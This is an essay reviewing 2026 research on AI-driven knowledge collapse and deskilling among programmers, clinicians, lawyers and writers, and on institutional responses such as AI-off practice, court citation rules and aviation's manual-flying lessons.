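Here a(t) is the AI's current answer and m(t) is a weighted average of people's current beliefs. The weights reflect whose views dominate the training data. The lower ρ is, the faster the AI updates. If both groups rely on the AI equally and more than 80% of the weight goes to city physicians, it moves the final answer even further from 12%. The error grows as the groups become more separate.

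Giving rural physicians extra weight doesn't reliably solve this. It can overcorrect when the groups are well connected, and it can also make matters worse when they are very separate. An AI developer is unlikely to know exactly how separate the groups are or how much each relies on the AI. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues prove that if the AI updates too quickly, essentially no choice of weights improves the outcome across a wide range of possible conditions, but some choices do if it updates slowly enough. With rapid updates, the AI soon trains on beliefs it has already influenced.

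In the model, specialised AIs do better than a single general one. They improve the answers on every topic if each learns from people with first-hand knowledge of its topic and those people trust it more than outsiders do. Replacing them with a general AI makes the answer on at least one topic worse. This is a reason to keep independent specialist sources, but it doesn't show that a current chat assistant is worse than a specialised one. A real assistant can learn from clinical trials and other new evidence, while the model only covers the sharing of what people knew at the start.

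### Losing what is rare or new

An AI may lose some knowledge altogether. Kallel and El Louadi credit Peterson with describing "knowledge collapse" before the 2026 models. According to *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026), Peterson argued that reliance on AI narrows public knowledge. For example, if an assistant usually mentions only the three most common causes of a symptom, physicians who rely on it may write less about the fourth, and the next model's training data will mention it less often. Fewer people could then know about the fourth cause, even if people learn as much as ever in total.

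Le shows how AI can lose rare material when it learns from its own output. In one experiment, a simple language model learned from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and each later version learned from text the previous one wrote. After twelve rounds, only 20% of the rare words remained. When 30% of the text in every round came from the book, 75% of them remained, and keeping all the earlier text prevented the loss entirely. Commercial models are far more capable and their developers can also keep old data, so these percentages don't predict what will happen to them.

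Facts that change require new data, so Le also models who would supply it. People can either find out a fact for themselves or ask an AI. A right answer is worth 1, but finding it out themselves reduces the gain to 0.7, while asking doesn't reduce it. If the AI is right 90% of the time, asking gains them 0.9 on average, so more people ask. Fewer people then write down anything new, and the AI's answers go out of date until it is right only 70% of the time. At that point the two choices are equally good, and people are no better off than they were before the AI existed.

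This differs from the collapse model, in which the AI stays equally accurate however little people know. Kallel and El Louadi suggest testing for collapse by watching whether AI recommendations get worse in fields that rely heavily on them. Such a decline would fit Le's model better, because in the collapse model general knowledge could disappear while the AI's advice on individual cases remained excellent.

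People do gain from the AI in Le's model if finding things out is harder for some than for others. When this difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 0.6, the average benefit is 0.84 with the AI and 0.70 without it. The people who would have found learning hardest gain most, while those who can learn easily keep doing so and supply the AI with new facts.

Making answers easy to check helps even more. Suppose working out an answer still takes everyone the original effort of 0.3, but a person can ask the AI, check its answer with an effort of 0.05, and work out the answer themselves if the AI is wrong. The average benefit rises to 0.93. People keep checking because they benefit from it, and what they write is correct, which keeps the AI accurate. With these numbers, this works only if checking takes an effort of less than 0.21. Le has not tested the result with real users, and for many questions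 in medicine and law, checking an answer properly takes nearly as much effort as working it out.

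## How do knowledge workers respond?

The risk of knowledge collapse depends on how far people cut back their own effort. Researchers have begun asking workers what they do when an AI can supply part of their expertise. Some delegate familiar work to it, some spend more time supervising it, and some take on work they couldn't do before. Others practise their skills without AI or resist it. Most of these studies cover programmers, and nearly all rely on self-reports.

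### Delegating familiar work

In August 2026, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues asked Microsoft developers whether AI let them do anything at work that they couldn't do before (*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*). The researchers work at Microsoft, the software-analytics company DX and Oregon State University. They invited 4,000 randomly chosen developers and analysed 331 answers. Three AI models sorted the answers into categories that two of the researchers had approved.

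| What the answer described | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Familiar work, done faster | 45.0% |
| Work once out of reach or not worth the effort | 36.9% |
| New work created by AI, such as directing agents | 12.4% |
| No specific task | 5.7% |

The 45% is a share of answers, not an increase in speed. Although developers were asked about new abilities, they most often said that AI helped with work they already did. They gave it repetitive tasks or left agents running during meetings. The results may overstate AI's benefits, because only 8.9% of those invited responded, the wording of the question encouraged positive answers, and Microsoft sells AI coding tools.

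Programmers can be careful about an AI's output and still rely on it heavily for information. For *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, university researchers de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) surveyed 119 software practitioners in 17 countries, most of them recruited through the site Prolific. Most participants would not be comfortable putting AI-written code into production without human review. Yet about half often or very often turned to an LLM rather than to documentation or colleagues, though senior staff did so less. The researchers aimed to explore the range of experiences, so the figure of about half is not an estimate for the whole profession.

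When asked about a day without these tools, 45 participants expected to work more slowly or with more effort, and 35 expected little or no difference. Some said they would wait until the AI was available again.

A programmer who reviews every line may still stop asking the colleague who knows why the code is written that way. One Microsoft developer was glad to solve problems without bothering a boss or peers. That is a benefit, but it also gives colleagues fewer chances to pass on what the documentation leaves out. People may also be less careful than they say. An interviewee in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) admitted to occasionally submitting AI-written code without adequate review.

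### From writing to supervising

Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed software engineers in October 2024 and again six months later. 95 engineers took part both times. In the second survey, 82% of respondents said they spent less time writing code when they used AI.

The engineers rated each kind of task from 1 (much less time with AI) to 5 (much more). Tasks that involve checking, such as testing and reviewing, started with a higher average rating than tasks that involve creating, such as design and writing code. Over the six months, the gap grew from 0.26 to 0.53 points. The shift was modest, and no single task changed significantly. Vella and Blincoe call the new work "supervisory engineering", which includes directing the AI as well as evaluating and correcting its output. Engineers felt more productive, but many found it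 harder to concentrate and found their work more mentally demanding.

Agents have since taken over much more of the coding. By August 2026, one Microsoft developer rarely opened a code editor except to compare versions and make small corrections, and another reported that AI wrote more than 90% of their team's code. Some developers now concentrate on specifying what the finished work must do and which tests it must pass.

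It is unclear which old skills people need to direct AI well. Engineers in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported doing less decomposition (breaking a problem into smaller parts) when they worked with AI, and the study notes that nobody knows whether directing AI well requires this skill. It also suggests that reading code is becoming less relevant, which is hard to reconcile with the common prediction that programmers will mainly become reviewers.

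Choudhuri and colleagues warn that some developers could become "hollow orchestrators", who approve work they can no longer judge. Their survey didn't test anyone's judgement, so it can't show how many developers this describes.

### Taking on work once out of reach

About two-thirds of the Microsoft answers about newly possible work described work that required skills, knowledge or capacity the developer lacked. The rest described work that developers could have done but had never found worth the effort. For example, one developer took an hour with AI to write a script that replaced 80 hours of manual updates. Writing it without AI would have taken about 30 hours, too long to justify, so the updates would never have happened.

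That developer knew enough to judge the script. Another, who had never had time to learn React, a popular tool for building web pages, began contributing to the visible part of a website. Someone in this position may depend on AI both to do the work and to judge it. The same can happen outside programming. In *Resume-ing Control* (2026), an interview study of recruiters, one participant used AI to write screening questions about an unfamiliar technology and admitted to "just reading from a prompter". A recruiter who does this may not be able to assess the answers.

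People can learn from this wider work if they make the effort. Some Microsoft developers had AI set them exercises in a new subject. But *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on the risks of AI, cites a study of knowledge workers who used AI to learn new skills. These workers were less able to answer technical questions about those skills and to recognise the AI's limitations, yet more confident in what the AI could do.

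### Practising without AI

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of workers trying to protect their skills. The researchers spent a year studying 42 people involved in cancer care at a North American hospital system with five sites, including physicians, physicists, administrators and dosimetrists, who design radiation treatments. The AI in the study was a commercial tool that proposes radiation doses, not an LLM. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and watched 52 sessions in which staff explained their thinking as they worked. Five of the six authors work at universities and one at Microsoft.

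Planning became 15% faster, but after some months a senior physician said, "My intuition is rusting." A faulty plan no longer set off the same immediate sense that something was wrong. One dosimetrist who used to draft three or four plans by hand now often stopped after one or two. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning without the AI. When researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan unaided, they took longer than they used to.

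Ehsan and colleagues call this "demonstrable deskilling", but they describe the exercise as informal and report no earlier test scores or comparison group. The exercise is good evidence that experienced staff felt a decline, but it gives little indication of how large the decline was.

A minority of participants took countermeasures. One participant made at least one plan a week without AI. A physicist had the team guess the AI's output before running it, and whoever came closest won a coffee. Another participant reviewed a case without AI after three instant approvals in a row. One recorded weekly manual practice as quality assurance, which made it easier to justify to management. These were personal habits, and the study did not test whether they preserved anyone's skill.

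### Resisting or leaving

Some workers respond to AI by competing with it. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld, 2026) surveyed 403 American writing professionals, deliberately recruiting people with both positive and negative views of AI. Writers who saw AI more as a rival reported putting more effort into their own skills since it appeared. Those who saw it more as a collaborator reported higher productivity and job satisfaction.

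The paper's abstract also links collaboration with long-term skill deterioration, but the results don't show this. Writers who saw AI more as a collaborator reported no less effort to maintain their skills overall, and slightly more effort on cognitive skills. The largest group, 146 writers, scored high on seeing AI as both a rival and a collaborator, and reported the most effort. Because the survey took place only once, it can't show whether seeing AI as a rival makes people practise or whether people who take pride in their skills are more likely to see AI as a rival.

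Staff at the cancer hospitals resisted quietly. They proposed a list of tasks that should never be automated. When administrators questioned the need for two physicists on each shift, one employee answered with records of people catching what the AI had missed. Participants felt unable to risk an open fight with management.

None of these studies shows how many people leave a profession because of AI. They mostly recruited people who were still in their jobs and used AI. Vella and Blincoe excluded 15 people from their first survey for not using AI assistants. Someone who had quit over AI would not have been eligible, so the surveys probably make successful adaptation look more common than it is.

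### Clients who arrive with an AI answer

Professionals' standing also depends on their clients, who can now consult an AI themselves. In June 2026, the American health-policy research organisation KFF (2026) found that 29% of US adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from about 17% two years earlier. In an earlier KFF poll, 80% of people had asked a doctor for health information or advice in the past year, while 32% had asked an AI. KFF also reported that younger adults were more likely to consult an AI and then not follow up with a doctor.

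TechRadar's *AI is making people less confident in professionals* describes a 2026 survey of 15,428 adults by Use.AI, a company that sells AI. After checking with an AI, 64% felt more confident about challenging professional advice, and 46% said credentials no longer carried the same weight. Use.AI calls this an "expertise recession". The company has an interest in that conclusion, and the survey relied on people's own impressions of how their attitudes had changed. Someone who asks a physician more questions may still trust the physician as much as before.

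Independent evidence shows no sign of a collapse in trust in doctors. KFF's polling dashboard, updated in July 2026, shows that doctors and other health care providers remain the most trusted source of health information across political parties and demographic groups. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, a Chinese survey of people who had used AI for health questions, found average trust scores of 3.82 for physicians, 3.66 for AI chatbots and 3.26 for search engines.

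*Patients using AI trust their doctors more* (Yesil, 2026) draws too strong a conclusion from the Chinese survey. The survey included only people who had used AI, so it can't show that they trust doctors more than non-users do. Respondents who thought more highly of the AI's answers tended to understand and accept their diagnosis better, and those who did tended to trust their physician more. None of this evidence compares trust in doctors before and after chat assistants became common, so whether AI has changed that trust remains unknown.

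Physicians are divided about AI-informed patients. In *Navigating the artificial intelligence-informed patient*, a survey of 393 physicians, 40.5% thought AI tools had a positive influence on the physician-patient relationship, 29.2% disagreed and the rest were neutral.

Patients may still treat the physician as the authority. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, an interview study, patients compared the AI's answers with their physician's explanations. They trusted the AI more when the two agreed and less when they conflicted. Agreement is weaker evidence that the AI is right if the physician has consulted the same AI, and patients can allow for that only if they know about it. Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, reports that 72% of US adults think it is extremely or very important that providers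 tell them about the use of AI in their care.

### Can workers see their own decline?

People are poor judges of how AI affects their work. Vella and Blincoe cite a trial in which developers took 19% longer with AI but estimated that it had made them 20% faster. The trial was small, and newer tools may well save time, but the developers were wrong even about something as easy to measure as speed.

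A loss of skill is harder to notice while the finished work keeps improving. Even the puzzle-solvers whose chatbot was wrong about half the time became more confident, and a lawyer who sees a year of good contracts has far more reason to feel confident. Using AI for a task can also feel like practising it. Varanasi and colleagues chose not to ask writers directly about skill decay, partly because people may be unaware of it.

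Workers' worries about losing skills are no more reliable as evidence than their confidence. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that 64.2% of respondents named skill degradation as a challenge, but notes that such answers don't establish a measurable change in ability. Clinicians' fears of losing skills don't establish one either.

### A self-check

Workers can find out more by testing themselves without AI at fixed intervals:

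1. Choose a skill that you need to catch the AI's mistakes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that automation in aviation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next. A programmer should therefore test finding bugs, not remembering commands.
2. Collect problems with known answers, such as old cases, and divide them at random into sets. A colleague can choose them if you might remember the answers.
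3. Complete one set now and another every three months, with the same time limit and no AI. Write down the score you expect before you mark it.
4. Mark each set against an answer key prepared in advance, and compare the result with your earlier scores.

Suppose a lawyer looks for 40 faulty clauses in each test:

| Month | Expected score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 32 |
| 3 | 32 | 33 |
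| 6 | 33 | 30 |
| 9 | 34 | 27 |
| 12 | 34 | 24 |

Someone who reliably finds 80% of such clauses would usually score between 27 and 37, so the result in month 6 is weak evidence of any change. The drop from 32 to 24 is larger than chance would normally produce. The lawyer's expectations rose over the same period, so they were no warning of the decline. Even with four tests a year, a fall of less than about nine percentage points from one year's average to the next could easily be chance.

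The test can also miss inattention on an ordinary day, because people try harder when they know they are being tested. Counting instant approvals, as one of the cancer specialists did, may be a better check for that. Repeating the test gives people some practice, which could hide part of a loss of skill. And the test can't detect never-skilling, because a beginner's scores may rise anyway.

If the lawyer's score falls, AI may be the cause, but the lawyer may also have handled fewer contracts that year. The lawyer can start reviewing a few contracts a month without AI and see whether the next scores recover.

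## What are institutions doing, and does it work?

Workers who want to test their skills without AI usually have to find the time themselves, whereas an institution can set aside time, require everyone to take part and act on the results. But so far, hospitals, courts, universities, employers and publishers have done more to make people check AI's output than to preserve the skills that checking requires, and hardly anyone has tested whether these measures work.

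### Medicine: AI-off practice without a timetable

Medical societies have started to warn about deskilling, but they ask for little that would prevent it. Kourounis and colleagues, writing for the European Society for Organ Transplantation, recommend periodic *AI-off practice*, which means scheduled work or training without AI to maintain or test a skill. The article they cite for this recommendation is about teaching ultrasound to kidney specialists. They don't specify how often the practice should happen, which skills it should cover or what to do about someone who does badly.

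*Artificial intelligence in echocardiography* (Bennett, Wild and colleagues, 2026) sets out the British Society of Echocardiography's position on AI that helps staff examine the heart with ultrasound. The society also warns of deskilling, and its main remedy is education in data, AI models and quality assurance. Such courses may help staff question a wrong measurement, but they don't give staff practice in taking measurements. Patients consulted by the society addressed deskilling more directly, as they wanted staff to keep the same level of skill for times when the AI is wrong or unavailable. Neither society calls for regular retesting or a change to recertification.

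The main drawback of practising with the AI turned off is the time it takes, and AI may not have freed up any time for it. Bennett and colleagues point out that many British centres already have automated measurement but still book 45 to 60 minutes for each scan. When the images are poor, staff have to correct the AI more often and measuring takes longer.

The colonoscopy studies offer some indirect evidence on whether AI-off practice works. The Polish endoscopists performed 47% of their later examinations without AI, yet their unaided detection rate still fell. If AI caused the fall, working without it about half the time was not enough to prevent the decline. At the Japanese centre, where half the rooms had AI, there was no such decline. But neither study was designed to test AI-off practice, and on an ordinary day without AI, endoscopists don't learn which growths they missed, so they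 may get little from the practice. A proper trial would give some departments AI-off sessions on recorded cases, mark the results, and compare those departments with others that carried on as usual.

### Courts: certificates and fines

Courts have made the most specific rules, nearly all of them aimed at unchecked AI answers. In Florida, anyone who signs a court filing, lawyer or not, now represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", as LawNext's *Florida Supreme Court Tackles AI Hallucinations with New Rule* (2026) reports. According to Workplace Privacy Report, the rule replaces various local orders, some of which required people to disclose their use of AI.

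New York decided not to require disclosure of AI use in court filings. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) bases this on the signer's responsibility for a filing, whatever tools they used. National Law Review's *Citation Not Found* describes stricter approaches by some individual judges.

| | What the signer has to do | Disclosure of AI use |
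|---|---|---|
| Florida, from 15 June 2026 | Vouch that every cited authority exists and is accurately cited | Not part of the new certificate |
| New York, from 1 June 2026 | Under an optional model rule, certify a careful review for invented material | Courts should not require it |
| Some individual judges | Verify the filing independently | Name the AI tool and mark the parts it wrote |

Looking up a citation takes little time, though reading the case takes longer. If the lawyer who signs a filing does neither, other people have to do it. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a case in which judges had to verify every citation themselves and ordered the lawyers responsible to repay the other side's legal fees.

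Penalties vary widely. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* reports that courts imposed sanctions of $5,000 in January 2026 and $250 in February. In March, a federal appeals court imposed a $30,000 fine, and one lawyer in Oregon was ordered to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs. In Mississippi, a judge fined four lawyers a total of $8,000 and barred two of them from the court for two years, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The judge warned against "serving as a rubberstamp when acting as local counsel", the role of signing filings that colleagues from elsewhere have prepared.

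Most people in these cases pay no penalty. On 8 May 2026, the 50 latest entries in Charlotin's database covered about two weeks. Of the 28 people representing themselves, most received a warning and none had to pay a penalty. Of the 18 entries for lawyers, nine list a penalty, from $1,000 to $17,200. Three of the 18 involved a specialist legal AI product, so output from these products also needs checking.

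It is unclear whether any of this has made people check more. Invented citations became less common worldwide during 2026, after the larger fines and around the time the new rules took effect, but Charlotin mainly credits better models. In Britain, however, the list in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) grew from 76 confirmed or suspected cases in early September to 100 eight weeks later, though some of the additions may be older cases. A better test would compare invented citations per 10,000 filings in Florida and in a similar state without such a rule, before and after June 2026.

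Certificates may do little because people can sign them without checking anything. National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) argues that the current mix of rules has done little to stop fake citations. It proposes a "Hyperlink Rule" requiring every citation to link to a reputable database or official website, so that a lawyer would have to find the case before citing it.

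Charlotin's entries suggest this rule could catch most of the current problem. The database records at least one invented item, nearly always a case, in 42 of the 50. Six involve only false quotations or misdescribed cases, which a link would make easier to discover but would not prevent. The rule could be hard on people without access to paid databases, unless courts accept free ones.

None of these rules helps lawyers learn or keep the skill of building an argument, since a firm could comply by having one person look up citations.

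### Universities: watching students work

Universities are mainly trying to prevent never-skilling, where students who rely on AI never learn a skill in the first place. Some have banned AI. Berkeley's law school, for example, bars it for most coursework, according to Hicks. But the school's graduates will enter a profession where AI is already common. In a 2026 survey, 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used it at work.

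In August, MIT (2026) released the findings of a committee that had studied the subject for five months. AI can now produce credible answers to almost any written assignment in MIT's undergraduate courses, so homework no longer shows what a student can do. The committee recommends oral exams, portfolios that students build over a semester, and homework followed by a discussion of it in class. It opposes a single rule for all courses but wants each instructor to publish a clear policy and the reasons for it.

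The committee expects these methods to require more teaching assistants, class time and rooms, and perhaps smaller classes. In a course with 300 students, a 20-minute oral exam for each would take 100 hours of examiner time, or 200 hours with two examiners per exam.

Supervised written exams are cheaper, and many instructors already give them more weight. The committee prefers them to online exams that use software to lock the student's computer, because it found that software unreliable and intrusive. But it worries that too much emphasis on exams would reward quick answers and give students less reason to work hard on long, difficult problems. It also advises against relying on AI detectors, because students can use other software to disguise AI text and the detectors may wrongly flag the writing of non-native English speakers.

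Supervised and unsupervised tests on the maths platform ALEKS showed opposite trends, so supervised exams clearly measure something that unsupervised work doesn't. Whether exams also make students learn more is less certain. In the Middlebury trial, students who used AI learned more than the comparison group, but both groups knew they would later be tested without AI, so the trial can't show what the test contributed.

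Yao notes that the MIT committee suggests letting students use AI freely on assignments if the main assessment prohibits it. The elite programming contests work similarly, and may filter out people who let AI replace their practice. But a contest can reject most entrants, while a university is supposed to teach the students it has admitted. With an end-of-term exam, students who relied too much on AI find out too late to fix the problem, so several small tests during the term would probably be more useful.

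The committee also heard that some instructors were considering replacing undergraduate research assistants with AI agents. At MIT, 93% of undergraduates take part in a programme that gives them research work. The committee argues that the programme exists to educate students and that its inefficiency is part of the purpose. A university can accept that inefficiency more easily than a company can, because its students and donors pay for teaching.

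### Employers: much concern and few plans

In a Boston Consulting Group survey of 70 senior executives, half already saw AI eroding skills in their organisations, and more than 60% expected this to become a serious threat within three to five years (Goel, Martin and Kaffe, 2026, *When Everyone Uses AI, Companies Risk Losing Critical Skills*). Yet only one company in ten had an organisation-wide strategy or a targeted initiative, and a third had never explicitly discussed the problem.

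In a larger survey by the consultancy Horváth, 74% of executives at 200 companies in Germany, the United States and the Nordic countries agreed that AI tools make employees "unlearn independent thinking" (osna.fm, *Will AI Skills Erosion Force Businesses to Retrain Workforces?*). Both Horváth and Boston Consulting Group can sell solutions to this problem, and neither survey tested any employees. Boston Consulting Group's figure of one half also comes from only 70 respondents, so it could be off by about 12 percentage points even if the sample was random.

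The measures that Goel and colleagues describe fall into several types:

- **AI-free sessions.** An Indian bank holds one on the first Friday of every month, with case studies, design exercises and team reviews. An American telecommunications company is introducing a yearly three-day event at which teams build a working prototype without AI.
- **Working first, then using AI.** At the oil company Shell, juniors have to define a problem, test their assumptions and produce a basic analysis before they can use AI to refine it.
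- **Assessment.** Managers at CNIL, the French data protection authority, assess whether employees can challenge AI output.
- **Failure drills.** Some companies plant false or unexpected AI answers in training exercises to see how employees respond.

Shell's approach has the best support from outside research. It resembles the method Ates tested, in which students judged their own drafts before seeing the AI's comments. Those students later did better without AI. Goel and colleagues report that Shell's juniors now ask better questions and work independently sooner, but give no figures or comparison group. The approach also helps only the juniors a company still hires.

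The bank's sessions are meant to counter the loss of skill, but they may train the wrong one. An accountant who spends a Friday discussing business cases won't get better at finding errors in a set of accounts. If each session lasts a full day, the sessions take up about 5% of working time. That would be a lot for general discussion, but perhaps reasonable for marked practice on the tasks that AI now does.

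Assessment can backfire. Leaders at Salesforce, a software company, found that changing how they evaluated staff while introducing new technology made employees anxious and distorted their performance. The company therefore kept its evaluation schedule the same, but began to reward people for sharing knowledge and for ideas that went beyond their own jobs. Employees are also unlikely to take practice seriously if their targets depend only on output. De Jong observes that such targets leave little room for reflection, and a manager who cancels one AI-free Friday to meet a deadline will find it easier to cancel the next.

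### Publishers: protecting the record from AI text

Websites and journals mostly try to keep bad AI text out of the public record, which does little to encourage people to contribute to that record. Stack Overflow banned AI-written answers in December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release, because they were often wrong but looked convincing. In 2023 the company told moderators to stop suspending people based on unreliable AI detectors, and moderators went on strike in response. The ban may have kept many wrong answers off the site, but it didn't stop the fall in new questions.

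In August 2025, editors of the English Wikipedia adopted a rule that lets administrators quickly delete articles with obvious signs of unreviewed AI writing, such as references that don't exist or sentences addressed to the person who asked for the text. The rule means volunteers don't have to debate each hopeless article. But people can get around it by removing the obvious signs before posting, and it doesn't add any new knowledge to the encyclopedia.

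Many journals require authors to disclose their use of AI. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing* (He and Bu, 2025) compared more than 5,000 journals and found that AI-assisted writing had grown about as quickly in those with a policy as in those without. Of the 75,000 papers published since 2023 whose full text it examined, only 76 disclosed any use of AI. This is some of the best evidence on any of these measures, and it suggests that disclosure rules barely work when nobody checks. The low rate of disclosure is stronger evidence against the rules than the growth in AI writing, because the rules aren't meant to reduce the use of AI.

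### What airlines learned about manual flying

Airlines were dealing with skill loss from automation long before people relied on AI answers. Autopilots control most of a normal flight, but pilots have to take over when something fails. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The crew, flying by hand, let the aircraft stall, and all 228 people on board died.

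In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advised airlines to encourage manual flying when conditions allowed. It had found an increase in manual handling errors and warned that constant use of automation could weaken pilots' ability to recover from a dangerous situation. The advice was voluntary, and three years later the US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the FAA was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. Since March 2019, a rule has required US airlines to train pilots in simulators to fly manually with unreliable speed readings and to recover from a stall.

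*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) examined which skills pilots lose when they rely on automation. Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their instrument scanning and control of the aircraft were mostly intact, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on did worse on these mental tasks.

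In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) asked 126 pilots to fly a precise landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, were less accurate than short-haul pilots, though a less precise pilot can still fly safely. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. The pilots were not randomly assigned to long or short routes, but the sample is large enough to make a loss of precision fairly convincing.

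These studies support regular practice, especially in diagnosing failures, but they don't show how many accidents it prevents. A falling accident rate can't show this either, because aircraft, automation and air traffic control have improved over the same decades.

### Where flying is a poor guide

A pilot's core skills change slowly, so a regulator can list them and keep testing them. Landing an airliner by hand, for example, requires much the same abilities as it did ten years ago. A programmer's work may change several times in that period, so a test of writing code without AI could preserve a skill that nobody needs.

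Flight simulators can reproduce rare emergencies cheaply and safely, and instructors usually know the right response. Trainees can also practice on old medical scans or contracts when experts agree on the answers. It is much harder to simulate a negotiation, a patient who leaves out an important symptom, or a software system that fails only when thousands of people use it.

The biggest difference is that pilots must be tested. US airline captains have to pass a proficiency check at least once a year, with another check or simulator training every six months. Most experienced lawyers face no comparable test of unaided skill, and programmers generally don't need a licence at all. Because the checks are compulsory, all airlines have to pay for training, and none can gain an advantage by skipping it. A law firm that sets aside a day a month for skills practice has to compete with firms that bill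 for that day.

### Which skills, how many people and how often

An institution that can't practise everything has to choose. Consider a hospital department with 12 echocardiographers, four of whom are at work at any time. AI takes most of their measurements, including the ejection fraction, which is the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves it with each beat. The department could divide its skills like this:

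| Skill | Who keeps it | How often to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising images too poor to measure | All 12 | Every six months |
| Noticing a conclusion that doesn't fit the measurements | Everyone who signs reports | Every six months, with planted errors |
| Measuring the ejection fraction by hand | Six people | Every three months at first |
| Putting routine results into standard wording | Nobody | Never |

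Everyone needs the first skill because they use it to judge when to distrust the AI. The second matters because a report might describe a narrowed heart valve as moderate when the measurements show it is severe. Measuring by hand is necessary when the AI fails or someone doubts its result, but one colleague on each shift can do the measuring for the others.

The number of people who need to be able to measure by hand depends on the rota. If three of the 12 can do it and the department ignores this when it plans shifts of four, about a quarter of shifts will have nobody who can (126 of the 495 possible teams). With six, this falls to 3%. Careful planning could put one of the three on every shift, but one illness or resignation would then leave some shifts without anyone who can measure by hand.

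How often to test depends on how quickly the skill fades and how much harm an unnoticed loss could do. Nobody has measured how quickly this skill fades, so the department could start with a test every three months and test less often if scores hold steady. Suppose each test has 20 stored scans, and the six people normally get 90% right. If accuracy fell to 80%, the drop would be hard to distinguish from chance variation in one person's results, but the group's combined 120 answers would more likely than not reveal it. Bennett and colleagues report that different observers' measurements of the ejection fraction have varied by up to 14% in either direction, so several experts should agree in advance on an acceptable range for each scan.

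If a scan takes ten minutes to measure, these tests would take 80 hours a year. That is about the length of 80 to 110 appointments, or roughly 1% of a year's work for a department that performs 10,000 scans annually. The other tests and any extra practice would take more time. A department unwilling to give up this time could test fewer people, but it should then decide what to do on days when the AI is unavailable and none of the tested staff are at work.

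The department would also have to revise the list after each major AI update. If a new version became reliable on poor images, fewer people might need to measure by hand. If it made subtler mistakes, the tests would need subtler planted errors.

Tests can't replace people who leave. If one of the six leaves each year and a newcomer takes two years to learn to measure well by hand, the department needs about two people in training at any time. They would have to measure scans themselves before seeing the AI's measurements, even though the AI could do it faster.
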